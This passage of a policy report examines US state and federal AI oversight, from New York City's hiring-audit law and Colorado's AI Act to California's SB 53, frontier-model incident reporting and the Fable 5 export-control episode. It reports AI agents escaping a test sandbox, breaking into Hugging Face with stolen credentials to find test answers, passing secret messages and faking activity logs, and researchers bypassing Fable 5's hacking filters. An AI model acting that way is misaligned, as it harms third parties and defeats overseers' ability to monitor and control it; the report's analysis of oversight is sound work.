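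The Comptroller also has less power over the city than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over states that license radioactive materials. The Comptroller can publish a critical report, but cannot put the city's programme on probation or take it over. In a separate report on the city government's own use of AI, the Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

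The department has become stronger since the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department's priorities include junk fees, subscriptions and personalised pricing as well as algorithmic decisions, so the new staff will have to divide their time between the hiring law and other work.

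More money will not solve a problem in the law itself. The city regulates employers, but the companies that develop and maintain the software are often elsewhere, and employers and their auditors usually lack full access to the model or its training data. Several states could instead share a testing laboratory, as the first section suggested.

### Colorado's AI Act never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad US law on AI in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. Legislators later delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

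In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. It argued that the law's duties were too vague and that an exception for software meant to increase diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, but only on the equal protection claim. According to the National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order against such laws. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, and a magistrate judge paused enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

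Legislators then introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and passed it by 12 May, with one vote against in the Senate and six in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, and no company ever had to comply with the 2024 Act.

The replacement for Colorado's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. The remaining provisions give rights to the people affected. A company must tell them when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

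These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are less useful against bias. A rejected woman who gets a human review learns about her own application, but not that the software passed 25 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women. The new law does not require anyone to calculate those rates. State discrimination law still applies, and companies must keep records for three years, so the attorney general could calculate the rates with a statistician's help. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and until 2030 must usually allow a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

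The law could still change or start late. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In its cover letter, the office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, while the privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules. Under the April court order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, even if those rules implement the replacement law. Legislators have probably weakened the equal protection claim by dropping the duty to prevent discrimination, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warned that the case could delay the law's start.

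Colorado's rules on insurers' algorithms remain in force, and insurers subject to them count as complying with the new law. Those rules cover one industry, which a state commissioner already regulated. The 2024 Act applied to almost every industry at once and imposed duties on developers with the money to sue.

### Four designs for one hiring tool

An employer with offices in New York, Chicago, Denver and Hartford will soon face a different approach to AI oversight in each city. The table draws on the laws already described and on *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

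| Place | Start | Main duty | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Audit for bias, publish the result, notify candidates | Biased software remains legal under this law |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects, notify employees | No duty to test; the state has postponed its detailed rules |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Notify people, explain rejections, offer human review | No duty to test |
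| Connecticut | October 2027 | Notify applicants and employees | No duty to test |

New York requires bias to be measured but does not forbid it. Illinois forbids bias without requiring tests for it, so an employer there might reasonably fear that testing would produce evidence for a lawsuit. Connecticut's law partly addresses this fear by letting courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

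Colorado's draft rules also address the loophole that weakened New York's law. They presume that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision agreed with it. The employer can rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the Chamber of Commerce, objects that a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. That will sometimes happen, but the employer knows how it made the decision and the applicant does not, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence.

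These differences are the kind of experiment supporters of state regulation hope for, and later laws have already borrowed from earlier ones. But states will learn little about which design reduces discrimination unless someone collects comparable hiring data, and three of the four laws do not require any.

### How California stopped Cruise

California's record with self-driving cars is better. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

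The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and the officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later reported that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

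Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, although the DMV's order applied only in California. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened its own investigation, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. Cruise later paid $1.5 million for sending NHTSA incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

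The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, so officials did not have to win a lawsuit or work out exactly why the software had failed. Cruise also could not have hidden the crash entirely. New York City's consumer department had neither advantage, since employers need no permit for hiring software and a rejected applicant may never know software was involved. California's officials were not necessarily more expert than New York's, and they learned a crucial fact only because another agency was also looking into the crash.

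The state had been less cautious before the accident. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which controls paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco. City officials objected, and the fire chief cited dozens of incidents in which driverless cars had got in firefighters' way. City officials knew the streets best, but they could not refuse because the state held the power.

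The federal government and the states still divide authority over self-driving cars. NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports and can order recalls. States decide who may operate on their roads, and they write the traffic and insurance rules. California requires one permit from the DMV for driverless operation and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Since July 2026, police there have been able to give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which was difficult before because there was no driver to ticket. Texas required no special permit for years, but a law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles.

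States have traditionally licensed drivers while the federal government regulated cars, a division that does not fit well when software is the driver. A federal standard for the software would regulate the driver, which has been the states' role. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to bar states from setting their own performance standards for automated vehicles, but the Senate did not pass it.

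### Attorneys general and ordinary consumer law

State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can act against AI companies even without an AI law, because every state bans deceptive business practices. In most states, an attorney general can demand a company's documents before suing, then ask a court for penalties and an order to change the practice. Attorneys general can also act against companies based elsewhere that sell to people in their state.

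Texas used this power in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. The attorney general's office alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and misleading. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a settlement to disclose how it calculated such figures and to tell hospitals about the product's limits. The state could challenge the advertised error rate without deciding what rate would be acceptable.

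The suits against OpenAI are much larger. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

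Lawyers know how to collect the evidence for a deception claim, such as advertisements, internal test results, emails and records of conversations. An attorney general usually has to prove only that the company's safety claims were likely to mislead people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would be very hard. States can also share the cost of expert witnesses by suing together. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen suits, where causation will matter more.

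New York City is moving towards the same method. In October 2026 Levine described a strategy based on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can already sue over deceptive practices, but it must complete a long rulemaking before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable. A bill introduced in November would remove that step.

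Consumer law is a poor substitute for checks before release. It punishes a company more easily for falsely promising safety than for releasing a dangerous product without any promises, so a company might respond by advertising less. Lawsuits against large companies often take years, and the children in the complaints may be adults by the time their cases are decided. If the states win, OpenAI will probably have to change ChatGPT for everyone, since running a safer version in only nine states would be awkward.

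## Can a US state oversee frontier models?

Hiring software and driverless taxis create local problems for state officials. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, though Oates's test would normally assign oversight of these risks to the central government. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage these risks. China requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but these laws do not.

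### One template, three versions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing much of the training after the first run. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

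The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) object that this definition leaves out disinformation and discrimination. But those harms need a different kind of regulator, and other state laws already deal with some of them.

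The next table also draws on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Its information on Illinois comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
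|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Closely follows the other two |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results |
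| What they file privately | Summaries, usually every three months, of risks from their own use of their models | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Regular summaries of the same risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
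| Offices in charge | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules; Attorney General sues | Emergency management agency and Attorney General receive reports |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in more than $1 million an hour, and the EU could fine it up to $300 million under its limit of 3 per cent of turnover.

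Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what legislators gave up to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature each year, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold.

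California and Illinois also restrict their own cities. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law goes further by reserving the regulation of AI to the state. State officials often resist similar limits when Congress proposes them for states.

California and New York have prepared for the federal government to take over one task, incident reporting. Their offices can approve a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule.

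### What the first year of SB 53 has produced

Outsiders do not know how many incident reports California has received. Developers file the reports confidentially with the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law does not cover them. The office must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of the combined reports in January 2027. Few companies are large enough to come under the reporting law, so it will be hard to write a useful summary without revealing which one had an incident.

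At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The best-known complaint came from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and the group said the company had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that its framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

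SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, so the Attorney General could take up a complaint like this. The state would have to interpret OpenAI's wording, which is ordinary legal work, and then determine how long the model could work on its own. That would require experiments on the model, which SB 53 gives the state no power to run.

No penalties under SB 53 are publicly known so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction, since it came from outside the government. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety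 incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. An engineer outside that role who notices strange network traffic would have to rely on older state law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but not necessarily those who report a danger that is legal.

### Why the summer's break-ins did not count

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and put them in a closed network, whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the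 test and got in with stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
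|---|---|
| Theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) | No sign of harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

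The last exception excuses only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED naturally reads it as covering OpenAI's test, but OpenAI designed that test to bring out hacking. In late August, after Snow testified, the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. On those facts the fourth category might well apply, although OpenAI could still dispute that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

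The state was in a weak position to judge this. The developer decides first whether an incident qualifies, and if it doesn't report it, officials have nothing to review. OpenAI let even METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

Legislators chose the narrow definition. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, which excludes most near misses. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable when criminals hack an AI company and steal customer data. But in this case the company's own models carried out the intrusion, and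 the people responsible for preventing a catastrophe need to hear about such events while the damage is still small. SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to reject it, and he vetoed it in September 2024, saying its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim about the break-in and had strong reason to defend his bill. But the break-in also changed minds in the industry. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which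 it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with the expertise to assess models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Later that month, on 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria and until 1 December 2027 to get the registry working.

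The order also asked the agency for advice on four possible changes to the law. The agency consulted four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and published its report on 18 November. The table compares the order with the recommendations as summarised in the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

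| What the order asked about in September | What the agency recommended in November |
|---|---|
| Certified auditors working on site in large developers' laboratories | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Independent checks of the safety documents that developers file | Baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies |
| A "kill switch" for frontier models, which auditors would keep testing | Verified shutdown plans, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
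| Loss-of-control incidents added to the reporting duty | Broader incident reporting |
| – | A power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input |

The recommendations go well beyond the order. Under SB 53 the state holds developers to safety practices they choose themselves, whereas under the November plan it would decide what counts as safe enough. Frazier objected that one state's training rules affect customers everywhere. That objection was weak against SB 53, which leaves models unchanged, but it would be strong against mandatory training standards or a cap on automated AI research.

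The shutdown power raises the same problem. California's order against Cruise applied only on the state's roads, whereas an order to shut down a frontier model could cut off a hospital in Ohio or a federal agency that depends on it. But if the model is breaking into other companies' systems, people in Ohio would probably want somebody to be able to stop it. A shutdown order would also not affect copies of a model whose weights the developer had already published.

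None of the November recommendations is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports praise from several safety groups, but it draws on the governor's press releases and quotes no critics. The bills will presumably meet the same industry opposition that narrowed SB 53.

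### Bullock's case against state audits

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that states can run a technical audit regime at all. His argument in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) is mainly about Illinois, the only state that requires audits of frontier developers.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence". It does not explicitly authorise any agency to write regulations that explain those phrases. An accountant auditing a company's books can look up detailed standards, but auditors of AI developers have nothing comparable for deciding whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from helping someone make a pathogen, so each auditor will have to decide what the phrases mean.

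The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose one firm wants four months and full access to test results, while another promises to finish in three weeks and ask few questions. If both can claim to meet the Illinois standard, a developer in a hurry will hire the second. The thorough firm then has to become less thorough or lose business. Bullock expects this race to the bottom to continue until only the threat of lawsuits after a disaster deters developers from hiring the most lenient auditors.

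Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them, but their audits are still useful. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies and punish bad work. So this conflict is tolerable if somebody competent supervises the auditors, but Illinois has not given anyone that job. Under New York City's hiring law, the city accepted bias audits that state officials later questioned, which shows what can happen without such supervision.

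Bullock's third point is that California's SB 53 sets no minimum quality for the frameworks it requires. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and protects its model weights. xAI complies with a short framework that describes its practices in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

The penalties make this worse. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, but not if the framework promises very little. OpenAI's framework was specific enough for the Midas Project to name a safeguard and question whether OpenAI had implemented it. A vaguer framework exposes a company to fewer complaints, so lawyers at every developer have a reason to prefer one, though competition for customers and staff may push developers to be more specific.

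Bullock also argues that no state agency can match federal agencies' decades of experience in writing complex technical regulations. New York's new office can issue regulations, but Bullock suspects that practical and constitutional limits would stop a state financial regulator from supervising Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. A federal discussion draft that Bullock analyses would have CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, license auditors.

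Bullock's argument compares existing state offices with a federal regulator that does not exist yet. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Department might not prioritize the work, and opposes the federal draft as written because it would displace too many state laws. Bullock also praised California's November report, so the argument allows for states acting first, but it gives reason to doubt that they could run the system well for long.

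Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no clear way of approving them. Since Bullock wrote in July, California has started to set up a system for certifying auditors, though it does not yet require any developer to hire one. Illinois officials might be able to treat a California certificate as evidence of "demonstrated competence" without changing their law. California's criteria are due eight months before the Illinois audit requirement begins, so there should be time to try this.

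### Does it help that the companies are in California?

According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. The figure covers AI companies of all kinds, but OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based less than an hour's drive away. California can protect whistleblowers, serve legal demands on the companies within the state and put inspectors in their offices. Bullock's remark that Illinois cannot competently run an audit programme for out-of-state companies is therefore a much weaker objection to oversight by California.

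The same geography gives California a reason to be lenient. The developers are large employers and taxpayers, and their founders and staff live there. In one year, California's politicians removed the audits, cut the maximum fine by 90% and narrowed the list of incidents, after the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Beijing's municipal government has a similar conflict, but China's national regulator has the final say on each new model. Nobody reviews California's decisions. Newsom has said that Congress could treat California's framework as a minimum standard, which would limit how lenient the state could be.

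California's conflict may have weakened. Since the break-ins, some of the companies have asked for more regulation, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. It is too early to tell whether they would support a bill that includes a shutdown power.

### How much expertise transparency rules need

A state can administer much of SB 53 with few specialists. An official can check that a developer has published a framework covering all ten required subjects, reviewed it within the past year and submitted its quarterly summary. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule requiring a particular safety test could be obsolete within months, but a duty to describe one's tests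 would still apply when the tests change.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because companies have most of the technical knowledge, while public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. They consider SB 53 a first step and say California still needs to strengthen independent testing, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

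Trusting developers' reports is easy under this design, but SB 53 provides little for verifying them. A developer might write in its quarterly summary that the risk from its own use of a new model is low. The Office of Emergency Services can file the summary, but someone has to know what evidence would contradict it to decide whether to believe it. According to Singer and colleagues, the choices California has to make early include how to sort incoming incident information and how detailed frameworks should be. Both choices require people who understand the models, even though the duties themselves are simple.

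People with the expertise to oversee frontier models are also in demand at AI companies. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

### Copying California

State laws can also shape national policy, even if they are not a good permanent solution. Bullock found that the federal discussion draft takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Congress had not passed anything based on the draft by early December 2026, but the drafters had a working text to start from, much as the designers of the national sulphur-trading scheme had learned from earlier state and local ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, reflected in the three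 laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The three laws may already work as a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, expects many developers to follow the strictest common rule everywhere. This takes little extra work when the duty is to publish something, because a framework that a company posts to satisfy California is also available in Texas. From January, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Audits and shutdown orders would be harder to reconcile, since two states could require different tests or disagree about whether a model was safe to run.

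States that copy another state's law also copy its mistakes. New York settled its final text in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Both states adopted definitions close to California's, including its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If the same kind of break-in happened in February 2027, a developer might conclude that the 72-hour reporting deadline did not apply. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation and may be able to close the gap that way, but Illinois would probably need new legislation.

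## What can only a national government do about frontier models?

New York and Illinois could copy California's law because running it takes little more than an office to receive documents and a prosecutor who can sue. But working out whether a model would help a hostile country's spies break into power stations takes secret knowledge of how those spies work, and keeping the model away from them takes legal power over foreign trade. In the United States, only the federal government has these, and a state could not acquire them by hiring better people.

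### Secrets, borders and treaties

Anyone can test whether a model finds software flaws that researchers have already published, but its training data may have included descriptions of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, is likely to know of unpublished flaws. A model that finds one of those probably didn't get it from its training data. The NSA also knows a good deal about the methods foreign attackers already use, so it can estimate how much a model would add to what they can do.

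Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because US law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists. A state official could not lawfully have the information needed to check a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb. In 2025 Anthropic said the federal agency in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories had given it a list of warning signs that was safe to share, which the company used to build a filter that flags worrying conversations. A state could use such a filter but could not have written the list. Some state officials hold federal security clearances, mostly for counter-terrorism work, but the federal government decides what they see.

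Protecting models from foreign theft also takes a national government. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their model weights, but California has no intelligence service to warn them about foreign spies. Economic espionage is also a federal crime. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

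The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign governments. In 2024 the American and British AI institutes agreed to test models together and did so. In 2026 both governments helped probe the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The federal government is also a large customer of AI companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in May the Department of War agreed with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, where state regulators could not observe them in use.

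In the European Union, member states hold most of these powers. They run the intelligence services and issue export licences under common EU rules, and only France has nuclear weapons. The AI Office therefore has to ask national governments for secret information about the models it oversees, whereas in the United States the states would have to ask the federal government.

### The June order on testing

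Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, changed minds in the Trump administration. Officials drafted an order on testing such models. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

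The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary procedure based on it. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to any other trusted partner. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems before attackers get similar tools.

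The 30 days therefore run before the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. The order covers only hacking. For biological and chemical weapons, the government relies on voluntary testing agreements between developers and CAISI, the federal testing body, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces back to the Biden administration. The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence. In a post quoted by PBS, the White House said overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the criteria for choosing models were vague.

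The administration finished its framework on time, and the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to it, but its rules are still secret. Fortune (2026) reported that the public does not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them, and criminals could exploit a list of unpublished flaws. But these reasons do not justify hiding the rules.

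Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised a protest letter signed by 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. The groups accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay confidential but asked for its standards, structure and procedures. They also argued that if only the largest companies have seen the rules, smaller developers can't prepare for them, and the large companies have had a chance to shape them privately. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised a related worry in June about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

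### What British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was one of the teams that tried to get round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says that it, the two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours on this in total. They found the safeguards much more effective than those of any earlier model, and nobody found a universal bypass, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. But the testers had only the weeks before release to look, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

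The institute also measures how well models can hack by letting them attack simulated company networks. Nobody defends these networks, so a successful attack shows that a model could work its way through a poorly guarded company's network, but not that it would get past alert security staff.

A private laboratory or a rich state could also build such a network. But it would have more trouble getting models with the safeguards turned off, which developers rarely give to outsiders, and it would lack the institute's contacts in British intelligence.

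### How Washington switched off Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the testing order, his administration stopped relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the filters and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Their report alarmed the administration, according to CyberScoop.

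On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

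Two weeks later a second letter let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. DW reports that Lutnick's final letter gave similar promises as the reason for lifting the restrictions.

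Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this account, but the government has published no evidence against it. In the administration's favour, the model had been out for three days and officials could not yet know how far the bypass went. If it had unlocked everything that Mythos 5 could do, waiting two weeks to be certain would have been a worse mistake than issuing the order.

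### Why lawyers doubted the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

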